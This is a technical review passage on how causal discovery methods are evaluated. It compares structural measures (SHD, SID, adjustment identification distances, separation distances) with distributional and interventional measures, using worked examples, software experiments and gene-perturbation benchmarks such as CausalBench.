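Suppose the true graph over V1 to V5 has an arrow from each variable to every later one, which makes 10 arrows. The recovered graph is the chain V1 → V2 → V3 → V4 → V5. It has 4 of the 10 arrows and no false ones, so its SHD is 6.

Someone who adjusts for parents gets 9 of the 20 effects wrong:

| Cause | True parents | Parent in the chain | Wrong effects |
|---|---|---|---|
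| V1 | none | none | none |
| V2 | V1 | V1 | none |
| V3 | V1, V2 | V2 | on V1, V4 and V5 |
| V4 | V1, V2, V3 | V3 | on V1, V2 and V5 |
| V5 | V1, V2, V3, V4 | V4 | on V1, V2 and V3 |

When V3 is the cause, the user adjusts only for V2, which leaves V1 as a confounder in the effects on V4 and V5. The effect on V1 is also wrong. V1 is not a parent of V3 in the chain, so the user estimates an effect on it, and no adjustment can remove the dependence created by the true arrow V1 → V3. Only the effect on V2 is right, because V2 is a parent of V3 in the chain and the user correctly assumes no effect.

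With p variables instead of five, each of the last p − 2 causes has p − 2 wrong effects, for a total of (p − 2)². With 50 variables, that is 2,304 of 2,450 effects, or 94%, and the share approaches 100% as p grows.

A user who adjusts for ancestors gets every effect right. The ancestors of V3 in the chain are V1 and V2, which are exactly its true parents, and the same holds for every other variable. The user also correctly assumes that a cause has no effect on variables that come before it. Henckel and colleagues prove that ancestor-AID is zero exactly when the recovered graph respects the causal order of the true graph, meaning that every true ancestor of a variable is also its ancestor in the recovered graph.

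The optimal set does worse here, with an Oset-AID of 6. In a chain, the only parents of the variables between T and Y are T and other variables on the path, so the optimal set is always empty. The empty set is correct for the effects of V1, but it leaves confounding in the effects of V2 on three later variables, of V3 on two and of V4 on one.

These differences can change which graph looks better. Compare the chain with a second recovered graph that has all ten connections but reverses the arrow between V1 and V2:

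| Recovered graph | SHD | Parent-AID (SID) | Oset-AID | Ancestor-AID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 6 | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Full graph with V1 → V2 reversed | 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

SHD and SID are both lower for the graph with the reversed arrow than for the chain. But a user who adjusts for ancestors gets 8 wrong effects from that graph and none from the chain.

### One missing arrow

The smallest example has two variables. The true graph is X → Y, and the recovered graph has no arrow. Suppose Y equals X plus noise, and X and the noise each have variance 1.

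| Effect | True size | Size for a user who adjusts for parents | Size for a user who adjusts for ancestors |
|---|---|---|---|
| X on Y | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Y on X | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

In the empty graph, neither variable has a parent, so the parent user regresses each variable on the other without adjustment. This gives the right effect of X on Y, even though the recovered graph has no arrow between them, but a false effect of Y on X. The ancestor user assumes no effect in either direction because neither variable is a descendant of the other. That is right for Y on X but wrong for X on Y.

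Parent-AID and ancestor-AID both equal 1, but they count opposite errors. A parent user who wants to change Y will find that setting X works, while an ancestor user will conclude that nothing does. SID assumes that every user is a parent user, so it does not penalize the empty graph for missing the one effect that exists.

The difference also appears in larger graphs. In Henckel and colleagues' experiment on 300 random graphs, each with about 30% of the possible arrows, deleting one arrow produced an average of 11.2 wrong effects under parent-AID, 5.9 under Oset-AID and 2.0 under ancestor-AID. The correlation between parent-AID and ancestor-AID was 0.09, and many graphs had a large parent-AID but an ancestor-AID of zero. The parent user makes more mistakes because a missing parent affects the estimates for nearly all outcomes, including those earlier in the order, where the other two users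 usually assume no effect.

When the researchers instead compared pairs of independently generated graphs of the same kind, the correlation between parent-AID and ancestor-AID rose to 0.74. So the choice of distance matters more for nearly correct recovered graphs, which are the kind good methods produce.

### Choosing adjustments or simulating interventions

All three AID users go back to the observational data for each effect. They use the recovered graph to decide which variables to adjust for, or whether to assume no effect, and then estimate the effect directly. Another way to use the graph is to turn it into a complete model. The user fits each variable's distribution given its parents in the recovered graph H, once, and then simulates interventions with the formula

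p(v | do(T = t)) = Π p(vᵢ | parents of Vᵢ in H),

where the product runs over all variables except T, and T has the value t wherever it appears as a parent.

With unlimited data, extra arrows harm neither approach as long as the recovered graph contains every true arrow. Missing arrows affect the two approaches differently. In the five-variable example, suppose that every true arrow has a strength of 1, every noise term has a variance of 1, and the recovered graph lacks the arrow from V1 to V3. V1 affects V3 directly and through V2, so its true total effect is 2. The ancestor user regresses V3 on V1 and gets 2. The simulator has only the route through V2. It fits 1 for the step from V1 to V2 and 1.5 for the step from V2 to V3. The second value is too high because V1 confounds V2 and V3. The simulator multiplies the two values and gets a total effect of 1.5.

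The simulator gets the effects on earlier variables right, since intervening on a later variable leaves them unchanged in both graphs. But of the ten effects on later variables, only the effect of V1 on V2 is right in general. The chain therefore gives a simulator 9 wrong effects, despite its ancestor-AID of zero. The full graph with one reversed arrow gives 8, so it again ranks ahead of the chain.

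Simulation would qualify as an identification strategy, because its formulas are correct whenever the graph is correct, but the verifier lacks a general algorithm. Distributional measures compare predicted with actual outcomes, so they are a closer test of a recovered model that will be run as a simulator than any of the three AIDs.

### Effects that the recovered graph leaves open

When a method returns a Markov equivalence class, the class may not uniquely determine some effects. It does not determine the effect of T on Y exactly when some path from T to Y begins with an undirected edge and has no arrow pointing back towards T.

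Henckel and colleagues assume that a user who meets such an effect would look for a better graph rather than pick a member of the class at random. The strategy therefore returns "none", and the verifier accepts this if the effect is also unidentifiable in the true graph.

The distance depends heavily on how the evaluator represents the true graph. Suppose the true graph is a chain of five variables and a method recovers exactly the right Markov equivalence class. If the evaluator also converts the true graph to its class, no effect can be identified from either, and all three AIDs are 0. If the evaluator keeps the true DAG, every effect can be identified from it but none from the recovered class, so all three AIDs are 20. SID ranges from 0 to 20 for the same result.

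Keeping the true graph as a DAG can penalize a correct result. When the true graph is fully connected, its class doesn't determine any of the effects, so a method that recovers the class perfectly scores 20. An empty graph scores 10 by ancestor-AID, since half of the 20 effects are absent. Henckel and colleagues recommend converting the true graph to its class when comparing methods that return classes. Their software can still compare a class with a true DAG, which is useful for evaluating such a method alongside one that returns a DAG.

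Extra edges are no longer harmless when we compare classes. If the true graph is empty and the recovered class is fully connected, every member of the class has an SID of 0 from the true graph. But the class doesn't determine any effect, while the true graph determines all of them, so the AID is 20, the maximum.

The AID software is fast partly because of how it chooses adjustment sets. Parent and ancestor adjustment use one set for each cause, whatever the outcome, so a single search outward from the cause in the true graph can find every outcome for which that set fails. For p variables and m edges, each search takes time proportional to p + m, and computing the whole distance takes time proportional to p(p + m). This grows as p² for sparse graphs and p³ for dense ones, compared with p⁴ · log p for the original SID algorithm. The optimal adjustment set changes with the outcome, which adds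 another factor of p.

Within one minute on a laptop, the software could compute parent-AID for sparse graphs of up to 13,601 variables, ancestor-AID for up to 8,211 and Oset-AID for up to 1,105. The older SID software could handle up to 256 variables. These tests used DAGs, but running time grows at the same rates for equivalence classes.

### Comparing separations

Two equivalence classes can have a parent-AID of zero even if they have no edge in common. Wahl and Runge (2024), in *Separation-Based Distance Measures for Causal Graphs*, give the example of two chains with the same variables in different orders. All the edges in each class are undirected, so no effect can be identified from either one, and a user who reports this for every effect is always right. Henckel and colleagues accept this result because the user correctly learns that the data can't identify any effect. Wahl and Runge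 object that a method could get a perfect score even though every DAG in its recovered class implies some wrong effects.

Wahl and Runge propose judging a class by its separations instead. A set of variables separates X from Y if it blocks every path between them, which implies that X and Y are independent given those variables. They argue that an evaluation should check separations because all members of a class share them and because they are what methods such as PC and GES actually infer.

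Checking every separation becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. Five variables give 80 combinations of a pair and a possible separating set, while 25 give about 2.5 billion. A separation distance therefore checks only one set per pair. For each pair without an edge in the recovered graph, a rule picks a set that separates the pair in that graph, and the evaluator tests whether the set also separates them in the true graph. One rule for DAGs uses the parents of both variables. For classes of DAGs, Wahl and Runge use possible parents, the variables that are parents in at least one member.

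A five-variable version of the two chains shows how the separation distance differs from AID. Let the true class be V1 — V2 — V3 — V4 — V5 and the recovered class V1 — V3 — V5 — V2 — V4. Six pairs have no edge in the recovered class. For two of these pairs, (V1, V5) and (V1, V4), the possible parents are V3 and V2, which also separate the pair in the true chain. The other four pairs are neighbours in the true chain, so no set of variables can separate them. The separation distance therefore counts four errors, while parent-AID counts none.

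If the separation distance is zero in both directions, the two graphs are Markov equivalent. Zero in only one direction does not guarantee this, because a fully connected recovered graph has no pairs to test and so scores zero whatever the order of its variables.

A separation distance can show whether a method has extracted the independences correctly. Its main weakness for someone who wants to intervene is that it is always zero between members of the same Markov equivalence class, so it can't show which member to act on. For example, a chain and its exact reverse have a distance of zero, although they disagree on every effect. Wahl and Runge recommend adding SHD or AID whenever a method claims to recover more than the class.

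With one of the rules, separation distances also work for graphs with hidden common causes, for which AID has no suitable verifier. Wahl and Runge know of no earlier causal measure for such graphs other than SHD.

### Signs in gene networks

Biologists often need to know whether raising one gene's activity will increase or decrease another's. Gene regulation databases usually record whether a gene activates or inhibits its target, but not how strongly. In *Practical causal evaluation metrics for biological networks*, Sato, Scutari and colleagues (2025) add the information about activation and inhibition to SID.

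In one example, gene A inhibits gene B, and B activates gene C. Raising A therefore lowers C. A recovered graph with the same arrows but activation on both predicts that C will rise. SHD and SID are both zero because the arrows are right. A drug developer who relied on this graph would push C in the wrong direction.

The sign-augmented SID (sSID) adds 1 − λ for each effect that SID counts as wrong, and λ for each effect that SID counts as right but whose overall sign differs from a known sign in the reference graph. The default λ is 0.5, so the example's two sign errors, in the effects of A on B and A on C, give an sSID of 1.

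A second recovered graph, A → B ← C with activation on both arrows, has three SID errors and two sign errors, which gives an sSID of 2.5. (The printed formula would give 3 because it omits the condition that SID must count the effect as right, but the worked calculation applies it.) One of the sign errors is the effect of A on C. SID counts this effect as right because a user who adjusts for parents would estimate it from the data despite the missing path. sSID counts it as wrong because the recovered graph has no path from A to C, and so predicts no effect where the reference has a negative one. Here sSID scores the graph's own prediction, as someone running a simulation would.

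Sato and colleagues also offer a weighted version that averages the signs over all routes between two genes. Unlike a single sign, this average can show that activating and inhibiting routes nearly cancel.

In their simulations, adding signs sometimes changed which method scored best. With 10 variables, GES had the lowest SHD and XGES, an extension of GES, had the lowest SID. DirectLiNGAM had the lowest sSID, although its SHD was the highest of all six methods. With 30 and 70 variables, XGES was best on all three measures. These are averages over ten simulated networks, and some gaps are small. With 50 variables, max-min hill climbing had an sSID of 796.2 and XGES had 798.9.

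The researchers then checked whether sSID picks more useful networks from real data. They recovered networks from gene activity in prostate tumours, used each network to predict every gene's activity from its parents, and trained a classifier on the predictions to identify advanced tumours. sSID selected the GES network, which performed best, with an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.764 (1 is perfect). SID and SHD selected a network from max-min hill climbing, which reached 0.744, while a random network reached 0.732.

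This is weak evidence that sSID predicts intervention success, because nobody changed the activity of a gene, and a network can help classify tumours without getting any causal direction right. The random network also had a lower SID than five of the six recovered networks and a lower sSID than three of them, which suggests that none of the methods recovered much of the reference network.

### Whether conclusions change in practice

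Some comparisons give the same result on both kinds of measure. *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* tested 12 methods on more than 2,400 simulated datasets that violated common assumptions in eight ways. Methods that search for a graph by gradient-based optimization held up well on both SHD and SID, except when the researchers rescaled the variables. The paper describes SID as focusing on differences in causal order, but that description fits Ancestor-AID instead. The five-variable chain has an SID of 9 even though its order is entirely right.

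In 2026, *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* reported SHD in its main text and ancestor-AID in an appendix for each of its experiments. Two of its three authors also developed AID, so its use there is weak evidence that others have adopted the measure. In one experiment, the two measures ranked the algorithms in opposite orders, with FLOP better on SHD and DirectLiNGAM better on ancestor-AID. That experiment used 50 random graphs, each with 50 variables that had eight parents on average, and 1,000 samples from each graph. The noise was uniform, which meets DirectLiNGAM's requirement for non-Gaussian noise.

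DirectLiNGAM first estimates an order for the variables and then chooses each variable's parents, which may explain how it can get many individual arrows wrong while keeping the order mostly right. DirectLiNGAM is the better choice in this setting for someone who plans to adjust for ancestors, even though its graphs contain more wrong edges.

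## Software and gene experiments: measuring how wrong the predicted effects are

The structural intervention distance (SID) and the adjustment identification distances count how many effects a user gets wrong, whatever the size of each error. Distributional measures also show how large each error is.

### Total variation distance

Garant and Jensen (2016), in *Evaluating Causal Models by Comparing Interventional Distributions*, measure the gap with total variation distance. For an outcome O under the intervention do(T = t), let P be the true distribution and P̂ the one that the recovered model predicts. Then

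TV = ½ Σ | P(o | do(t)) − P̂(o | do(t)) |,

where the sum runs over every value o of the outcome. For a continuous outcome, an integral replaces the sum. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any single event.

In the kidney-stone example, the correct graph gives a success rate of 83.3% if everyone has open surgery, and the reversed graph gives 78.0%. The failure rates differ by the same 5.3 points, so the distance is ½ (0.053 + 0.053) = 0.053.

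Garant and Jensen illustrate the advantage over structural measures with two independent causes, V1 and V2, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The outcome is V3 = V1 + 0.1 · V2 + noise, where the noise also has variance 1. One recovered graph lacks the strong arrow V1 → V3, and another lacks the weak arrow V2 → V3.

| Missing arrow | SHD | SID | TV with the other cause fixed | TV averaged over the other cause |
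|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 → V3 (strength 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| V2 → V3 (strength 0.1) | 1 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.056 |

Each distance compares the predicted and actual distributions of V3 after someone sets the missing cause to 2. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ and averages d apart, TV = 2Φ(d / 2σ) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Without the strong arrow, the model predicts an average of 0 when the true average is 2, which gives 2Φ(1) − 1 = 0.68. Without the weak arrow, the averages differ by 0.2, which gives 0.08.

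The published distances, 0.68 and 0.08, are calculated with the other cause held fixed. In a whole population, V1 varies too, which raises the standard deviation of V3 to about 1.41 and makes a shift of 0.2 harder to notice. The distance for the weak arrow then falls to 0.056. The distance for the strong arrow barely changes, because V2 adds little variation.

SID and total variation each detect one wrong effect per graph here. SID detects the error in the effect of V3 on the missing cause, which arises when a user adjusts for parents, and total variation detects the error in the effect of the missing cause on V3, which arises in Garant and Jensen's simulated interventions.

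To score a whole graph, Garant and Jensen add up the distances over all ordered pairs of variables. The analyst chooses one intervention value for each cause and can restrict the sum to a few treatments and outcomes of interest.

### Experiments on real software

Calculating a distributional measure requires knowing an intervention's actual effect. Garant and Jensen got this information from three large, complex software systems that were not built to test causal discovery. In software, the same subject can go through every combination of treatments, starting from the same state each time, which is impossible with patients.

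| System | Subjects | Settings varied | Examples of outcomes | Covariate used to bias the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java Development Kit | 473 open-source projects | Compiler optimization, debugging symbols, garbage collection, code obfuscation | Compilation time, memory use, code size | Number of documentation comments in the project's tests |
| Postgres, a database system | 11,252 user-written queries | Indexing, page cost estimates, working memory | Run time, blocks of memory read | Number of rows the query returns |
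| Web requests | 4,350 websites | Mobile browser identity, proxy server, compression | Response time, page size | Type of web server |

The counts come from a later paper by the same group, *The Case for Evaluating Causal Models Using Interventional Measures and Empirical Data* (Gentzel, Garant and Jensen, 2019). Every setting has two values, so the four Java settings give 16 combinations, and the other two systems have 8 each. That makes 7,568 combinations of subject and settings for Java, 90,016 for Postgres and 34,800 for web requests.

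A full factorial experiment like this has no confounding, which would make the task unrealistically easy for a method meant for observational data. The researchers therefore kept only one run per subject and biased the choice using the subject's covariate, which made each setting more likely to be on or off, much as a database administrator might choose settings after looking at a query. A parameter β controlled the strength of this bias. When β was 0, the choice was random, and when it was 3 or more, the covariate almost determined the choice.

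The discovery methods used only the biased sample, while the full experiment supplied the correct effects. Gentzel and colleagues acknowledge that the rule for assigning treatments is artificial, although the outcomes are real. Real administrators may also choose settings for unrecorded reasons.

### Extra arrows and missing arrows

Garant and Jensen used these systems to compare the damage from extra and missing arrows. For each system, they built a correct model of which settings affect which outcomes. Then, one setting at a time, they either added arrows from that setting to every outcome or deleted all its arrows to outcomes. The bias was moderate (β = 1). The table gives medians, with the range of total variation in brackets.

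| System | Subjects used | Change | SID | SHD | Total variation, summed over effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 473 | Extra arrows | 0 | 3 | 0.17 (0.04 to 0.21) |
| Java | 473 | Missing arrows | 5 | 2 | 0.41 (0.22 to 0.58) |
| Postgres | 5,000 | Extra arrows | 0 | 1 | 0.06 (0.00 to 0.09) |
| Postgres | 5,000 | Missing arrows | 6 | 4 | 0.35 (0.17 to 0.61) |
| Web requests | 2,599 | Extra arrows | 0 | 2 | 0.06 (0.06 to 0.09) |
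| Web requests | 2,599 | Missing arrows | 6 | 3 | 0.25 (0.22 to 0.30) |

On the Java data, the typical model with missing arrows has a lower SHD than the typical model with extra arrows, but its total variation is more than twice as high, so SHD ranks the two kinds of error in the wrong order. SID ranks them correctly in all three systems. However, it gives every model with extra arrows a perfect score, even though the extra arrows made the predicted effects less accurate when there were only 473 projects to estimate them from.

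Extra arrows make the predicted effects less accurate in small samples because the researchers fitted each variable's probabilities as a table, with one row for every combination of its parents' values. An extra parent with two values doubles the number of rows, which leaves half as many cases, on average, to estimate each row.

Garant and Jensen conclude that missing arrows did two to five times as much damage as extra ones. That ratio compares whole models, which didn't all have the same number of errors. In Postgres, the typical altered model had four missing arrows or one extra arrow. Dividing the medians by these counts gives roughly 0.09 per missing arrow and 0.06 per extra one, a much smaller gap. Each row of the table summarizes only three or four models, one per setting. The reference distributions came from the fitted correct model, so the distances leave out any error in that model.

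### Weak dependence and changed rankings

In simulated data, Garant and Jensen made the dependence between variables ten times stronger or weaker than usual. Weaker dependence raised SHD and SID but lowered total variation.

The three-variable example suggests why. With the other cause held fixed and a 5% false-alarm rate, a test needs about 15 samples for an 80% chance of detecting the strong arrow, but about 800 for the weak one. A discovery method will therefore often miss weak arrows. Each missed weak arrow adds as much to SHD as a missed strong one, but leaving out the weak arrow in this example changes the predicted distribution of V3 very little.

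The ranking of methods changed as well. Garant and Jensen compared the PC algorithm, greedy equivalence search (GES) and max-min hill climbing (MMHC). MMHC uses independence tests to narrow the possible edges, then searches for the best-scoring graph. They generated 30 random graphs with 14 variables and drew 5,000 samples from each, using three common ways of simulating data. When a method returned an equivalence class, they averaged each measure over the class's members, or over 100 random members if the class had more than 100.

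GES did no better than MMHC or PC on SHD and SID, but it was consistently the best on total variation. In one of the three kinds of data, MMHC also scored better than PC on both structural measures, while total variation showed no significant difference between them.

Gentzel and colleagues later reported that GES also did best overall on the three software systems. To check whether realistic simulated data would have given the same ranking, they learned a graph from each real dataset, generated new data from it and ran the three methods again. Some rankings matched those on the real data, but the Postgres ranking did not. The results also depended on which algorithm had learned the graph, so even with an interventional measure, unrealistic test data can make the wrong method look better.

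### How closely SHD tracks total variation

In a further simulation, Gentzel and colleagues plotted SHD against total variation for many recovered graphs. For GES, the two measures were only very weakly related, and many graphs did well on one and badly on the other. SHD and SID were strongly related to each other. For PC, however, SHD and total variation were clearly related. They accept that SHD can therefore be a decent substitute for total variation in some cases, but a researcher is unlikely to know in advance which ones.

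Few researchers had checked how accurate the predicted effects were. The same paper surveys 111 papers on causal modelling algorithms, published between 2014 and 2018 at five major conferences and at the causality workshops of one of them. Of the 91 that reported an evaluation, 50 used structural measures, 42 of them exclusively. Only 13 used interventional measures, and only 6 of those did so on real data. The later review by Brouillard and colleagues, which covers papers up to 2024, found little change. For example, fewer than 5% of studies that used the popular Sachs dataset scored predictions about interventions, although the dataset includes data from several interventions.

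The Sachs data record the levels of 11 proteins and lipids in human immune cells, and researchers usually score recovered graphs against a network based on earlier biological literature. *PACER* reports both SHD and SID on these data for seven methods that use the interventions, and the two measures order 13 of the 21 pairs of methods differently. IGSP has the lowest SHD of the seven (18) and the highest SID (54). CAM has the lowest SID (20) but an SHD of 35, because it returned 46 arrows, of which 12 were correct. Neither score tests a prediction against an experiment, and the reference network may contain mistakes.

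### The same graph with opposite effects

A graph can be entirely correct and still lead to the wrong decision. Peyrard and West (2020), in *A Ladder of Causal Distances*, compare two models in which A is the daily dose of a drug and B is the improvement in life expectancy:

- Model 1: B = A + noise
- Model 2: B = −A + noise

Both models have the graph A → B, so the SHD and SID between them are 0. But if everyone takes a dose 3 above the average, model 1 predicts an average improvement of 3 and model 2 predicts an average loss of 3.

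Observational data may barely distinguish the two models. Suppose the dose varies only a tenth as much as the noise. The correlation between A and B is then about 0.1 in one model and −0.1 in the other. If someone fits a line to 100 patients from model 1, where the true slope is 1, the estimate has a standard error of 1 and has the wrong sign about one time in six. When the sign is wrong, that person recommends the opposite policy despite having the right graph.

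Peyrard and West define an interventional distance (ID) that detects this. It starts from an observational distance (OD), which is the distance between the two models' distributions when nobody intervenes. Any distance between distributions will do, and they use the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which values must move to turn one distribution into the other. With p variables and equal weights,

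ID = (OD + Σ average distance under do(Xᵢ = x)) / (p + 1),

where the sum runs over the variables and each average is over the values x that someone might set. In the drug example, ID is about 0.63 when the dose and the noise vary equally, and 0.34 when the dose varies a tenth as much. SID is 0 in both cases.

An SID of 0 guarantees correct effects if the two models also have the same observational distribution. Peyrard and West prove that SID is then 0 exactly when ID is 0, assuming faithfulness and some other standard conditions. In practice, the user needs enough data and a flexible enough model to estimate the observational distribution correctly.

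SID counted the wrong effects exactly in Peters and Bühlmann's simulations because they used the true model's covariances for both graphs, so only the graph could cause errors. In the drug example, the graph is right but the estimate is wrong, a kind of error their simulations excluded.

Across 90 pairs of random models, Peyrard and West found little correlation between ID and SID. This is weak evidence about discovery methods, because two random models differ in their parameters as well as their graphs, while a recovered model has parameters fitted to data from the true model. Their comparison of discovery methods is more informative. They gave each method 2,000 observations from a known network and fitted the parameters in the same way for every recovered graph.

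One of the networks, Earthquake, has five variables. Four methods had an SID of 0, with IDs of 4.8, 4.8, 6.2 and 8.0. Three others had SIDs of 16 to 20, out of a maximum of 20, and IDs of 9.1 to 10.6. SID therefore separated the better methods from the worse ones but did not reflect a large difference among the better ones. The method with an ID of 8.0 had an SHD of 5, while the other three had an SHD of 1. An SID of 0 rules out missing and reversed arrows, so that method's five errors must all be extra arrows, which also hurt the Java models.

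On the 27-variable Insurance network, SID and ID hardly agreed. MMPC had the highest SID of the seven methods, 682 out of a possible 702, but the lowest ID. SID misranked 12 of the 21 pairs of methods relative to ID. However, the IDs ranged only from 5.07 to 5.60 and were estimated from samples, so some of their order may be noise.

### A continuous version of SID

In *A continuous Structural Intervention Distance to compare Causal Graphs*, Dhanakshirur, Laumann and colleagues (2023) still adjust for parents, but they add up the sizes of the differences between predicted effects instead of counting the differences. For each ordered pair of variables, they estimate the effect from the same data with each graph. If a graph has no directed path from the cause to the outcome, they take its prediction to be no effect. They use a kernel method to represent the two predicted distributions as points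 in a space of functions, and measure the distance between the points. They average this distance over the observed values of the cause and rescale the result so that the outcome's units don't matter.

Their example resembles Garant and Jensen's but has arrow strengths of 10 and 1. Omitting either arrow gives an SHD and an SID of 1. The continuous SID is 0.39 when the strong arrow is missing and 0.23 when the weak one is missing.

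Another experiment compared methods on 100 random graphs of each size, with 100 samples from each graph. Lower scores are better on all three measures.

| Variables | Method | SHD | SID | Continuous SID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | PC | 10.3 | 37.2 | 20.2 |
| 10 | GES | 9.7 | 25.9 | 23.5 |
| 20 | PC | 53.1 | 267.9 | 83.3 |
| 20 | GES | 47.6 | 248.2 | 134.4 |

With both 10 and 20 variables, GES scores better than PC on SHD and SID but worse on the continuous SID. The difference on the continuous SID is only about two standard errors with 10 variables but far larger with 20. A third method, ICA-LiNGAM, scores best on every measure, so the top choice is the same whichever measure is used.

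Garant and Jensen's study found the opposite for GES, which looked better on total variation than on the structural measures. The two studies used different data, sample sizes and distances. Together they suggest that structural measures don't consistently overrate or underrate a particular method, so no simple correction to SHD would recover the right ranking.

### Predicting unseen gene perturbations

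Biologists can now use CRISPR tools to intervene on genes on a large scale. They switch off or weaken a chosen gene in each cell, then measure the activity of thousands of genes in that cell. But nobody knows the full true graph. Databases of known gene interactions are incomplete and often based on other cell types, so an arrow missing from them may still be real.

One solution is to hold back some interventions. The method learns a model from unperturbed cells and some of the perturbations, and the evaluator then scores it on cells with perturbations that the method never saw. For a cell in which someone perturbed gene i, the held-out interventional likelihood uses the score

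Σ log p(xⱼ | parents of j in H),

where H is the recovered graph and the sum runs over every gene except i. The sum leaves out gene i because the experimenter controlled it. If H has no cycles, the result is the log of the probability density that the model gives to the rest of the cell's measurements. Averaging over cells gives the model's score, and papers often flip the sign so that lower is better.

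A two-gene example shows how scoring predictions about interventions can reveal a reversed arrow. Suppose X causes Y through Y = X + noise, where X and the noise are independent and normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The graphs X → Y and Y → X fit observational data equally well. If an experiment sets Y to 3, X keeps its mean of 0 and variance of 1. The correct model predicts this and has an average log-likelihood of −1.42 per cell. The reversed model predicts a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.5 for X, and its average log-likelihood is −3.82.

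*PACER* applies this test to melanoma cells, with nearly 1,000 genes and 248 perturbations. Its new method had the best likelihood and the lowest average error of four methods in all three experimental conditions. The better predictions don't show that the network has more correct arrows, because a method can also raise its likelihood by modeling the noise in gene measurements more accurately.

### CausalBench

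*CausalBench* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark built from perturbation experiments on two human cell lines, K562 and RPE1. Each dataset has about 163,000 cells, with 622 perturbed genes in K562 and 383 in RPE1. The benchmark holds back 20% of the cells for each perturbation, so the test uses new cells but the same perturbations. A method only has to return a list of arrows, so it doesn't need a full causal model.

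The benchmark has two main statistical scores. The mean Wasserstein distance measures how much B's activity differs between unperturbed cells and cells with A perturbed, for each predicted arrow A → B, and averages the result over the arrows. Higher is better. The false omission rate is the share of pairs left out by the method in which perturbing A changes B, and lower is better. *GPO-VAE* (2025) describes a typical calculation, which samples 500 omitted pairs and tests each for a change at the 5% significance level.

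*The CausalBench challenge* (2023) notes a trade-off between the two scores. A method that returns only a few very strong effects gets a high mean distance but misses many real effects.

Both scores also measure total effects, including indirect ones. Suppose the true graph is A → B → C, and perturbing a gene clearly changes every gene downstream of it. Of the four ordered pairs without an arrow, only A to C shows a change, because A affects C through B. If every pair without an arrow counts as an omission, the true graph has a false omission rate of 25%. Adding the false arrow A → C reduces the rate to 0 and, if the effects are equally strong, doesn't lower the mean Wasserstein distance. An evaluator could avoid this by counting only pairs with no directed path between them as omissions.

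*PSGRN*, a 2026 method, uses a related definition of precision. A predicted arrow counts as correct if perturbing the first gene significantly changes the second. In the example, the false arrow A → C would count as correct.

The two CausalBench scores often disagree. The table shows four of the methods in *PACER*'s comparison. Sortnregress is a simple baseline that orders genes by how much their activity varies and then runs regressions. DCDI-G and SDCD search for a graph by continuous optimization. The PACER variant shown allows arrows only from genes already known to regulate others.

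| Method | Wasserstein, RPE1 | False omissions, RPE1 | Wasserstein, K562 | False omissions, K562 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACER variant | 0.213 | 14.8% | 0.183 | 19.0% |
| DCDI-G | 0.194 | 14.2% | 0.183 | 18.4% |
| Sortnregress | 0.157 | 11.0% | 0.161 | 17.2% |
| SDCD | 0.126 | 15.4% | 0.186 | 19.2% |

In that comparison, the PACER variant has the highest Wasserstein score on RPE1, and SDCD has the highest on K562. Sortnregress has the lowest false omission rate on both. But the false omission rates on K562 range only from 17.2% to 19.2%. They are all multiples of 0.2%, as a sample of 500 pairs would produce. A rate near 18% from 500 pairs has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the whole spread could be due to chance.

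### Do these scores agree with edge recovery?

In the first CausalBench results, Chevalley and colleagues found that methods that use interventional data did no better than methods that use only observational data. This conflicts with tests on simulated data with a known graph, where the methods that use interventional data do better.

Sprengel and Velten (2026), in *Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference*, tested methods on both simulated and real gene data. For the simulations they knew the true graph and scored edges with F0.5, a version of F1 that gives more weight to precision. With ten genes and no measurement noise, the results were:

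| Method | Approach | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AVICI | Neural network trained in advance on simulated causal models | 0.92 |
| DCDI | Continuous optimization of a causal model | 0.90 |
| Mean Difference | Average change in each gene under each perturbation | 0.80 |
| GIES | GES extended to interventional data | 0.76 |
| GRNBoost2 | Predicts each gene from the others, without using the perturbations | 0.53 |

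Mean Difference was among the best methods on CausalBench but came third here. Its success on CausalBench is unsurprising because it selects the pairs with the largest average change under perturbation, which is close to what the Wasserstein score measures. A simple method designed around effects can do well on that score without separating direct from indirect causes. The order of the top four methods here is uncertain, because their averages come from only five simulated datasets and have standard errors of about 0.1.

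Sprengel and Velten found that performance was unreliable on real melanoma cells. They used the Wasserstein score and a second test, which allows for indirect effects by comparing each perturbed gene's descendants in the recovered graph with the genes whose activity changed significantly. If the true graph is A → B → C, it passes this test without an arrow from A to C. A correct graph can still score worse if a downstream effect is too weak to detect. Sprengel and Velten say that even together, these scores cannot prove that a network is accurate.

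Their real and simulated tests used different networks, so they don't show whether the perturbation scores would rank methods correctly when the true graph is known. *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* (2025) used a model to predict the outcomes of perturbations that nobody had run, and added the predictions to the real data. Discovery methods then had a significantly lower false omission rate, which means they missed fewer effects but didn't necessarily find more direct connections.

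### What the measures cost

Distributional measures need far more computation than graph distances. To estimate ID by simulation, an evaluator sets each of p variables to l different values and draws k samples for each value, which takes p · l · k samples per model. With 50 variables, 100 values and 1,000 samples, the total is 5 million. Real interventions take even more resources. Gentzel and colleagues started with 2,500 Java projects, but only 473 compiled and ran without manual help, and those took 35 days of processor time.

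In Sprengel and Velten's simulations, the discovery methods AVICI and DCDI became competitive only with about 2,800 samples for 10 genes and 4,400 for 40 genes. In their real data, the number of cells per perturbation ranged from 3 to 435. A poor score on a small sample may therefore reflect the shortage of data more than the method's ability to find the graph.

The results also depend on which interventions the evaluator chooses. In the example with V1 and V2, setting V1 to 0 hides the missing strong arrow, because both models then predict the same distribution of V3. Setting V1 to 0.1 gives a total variation of 0.04, which is less than the 0.056 from the missing weak arrow when V2 is 2, so the order of the two graphs reverses. Peyrard and West average over many values and let the user give more weight to important interventions. Dhanakshirur and colleagues use the values that occur in the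 data by default, which suits a user who plans modest changes but is less informative about extreme ones.

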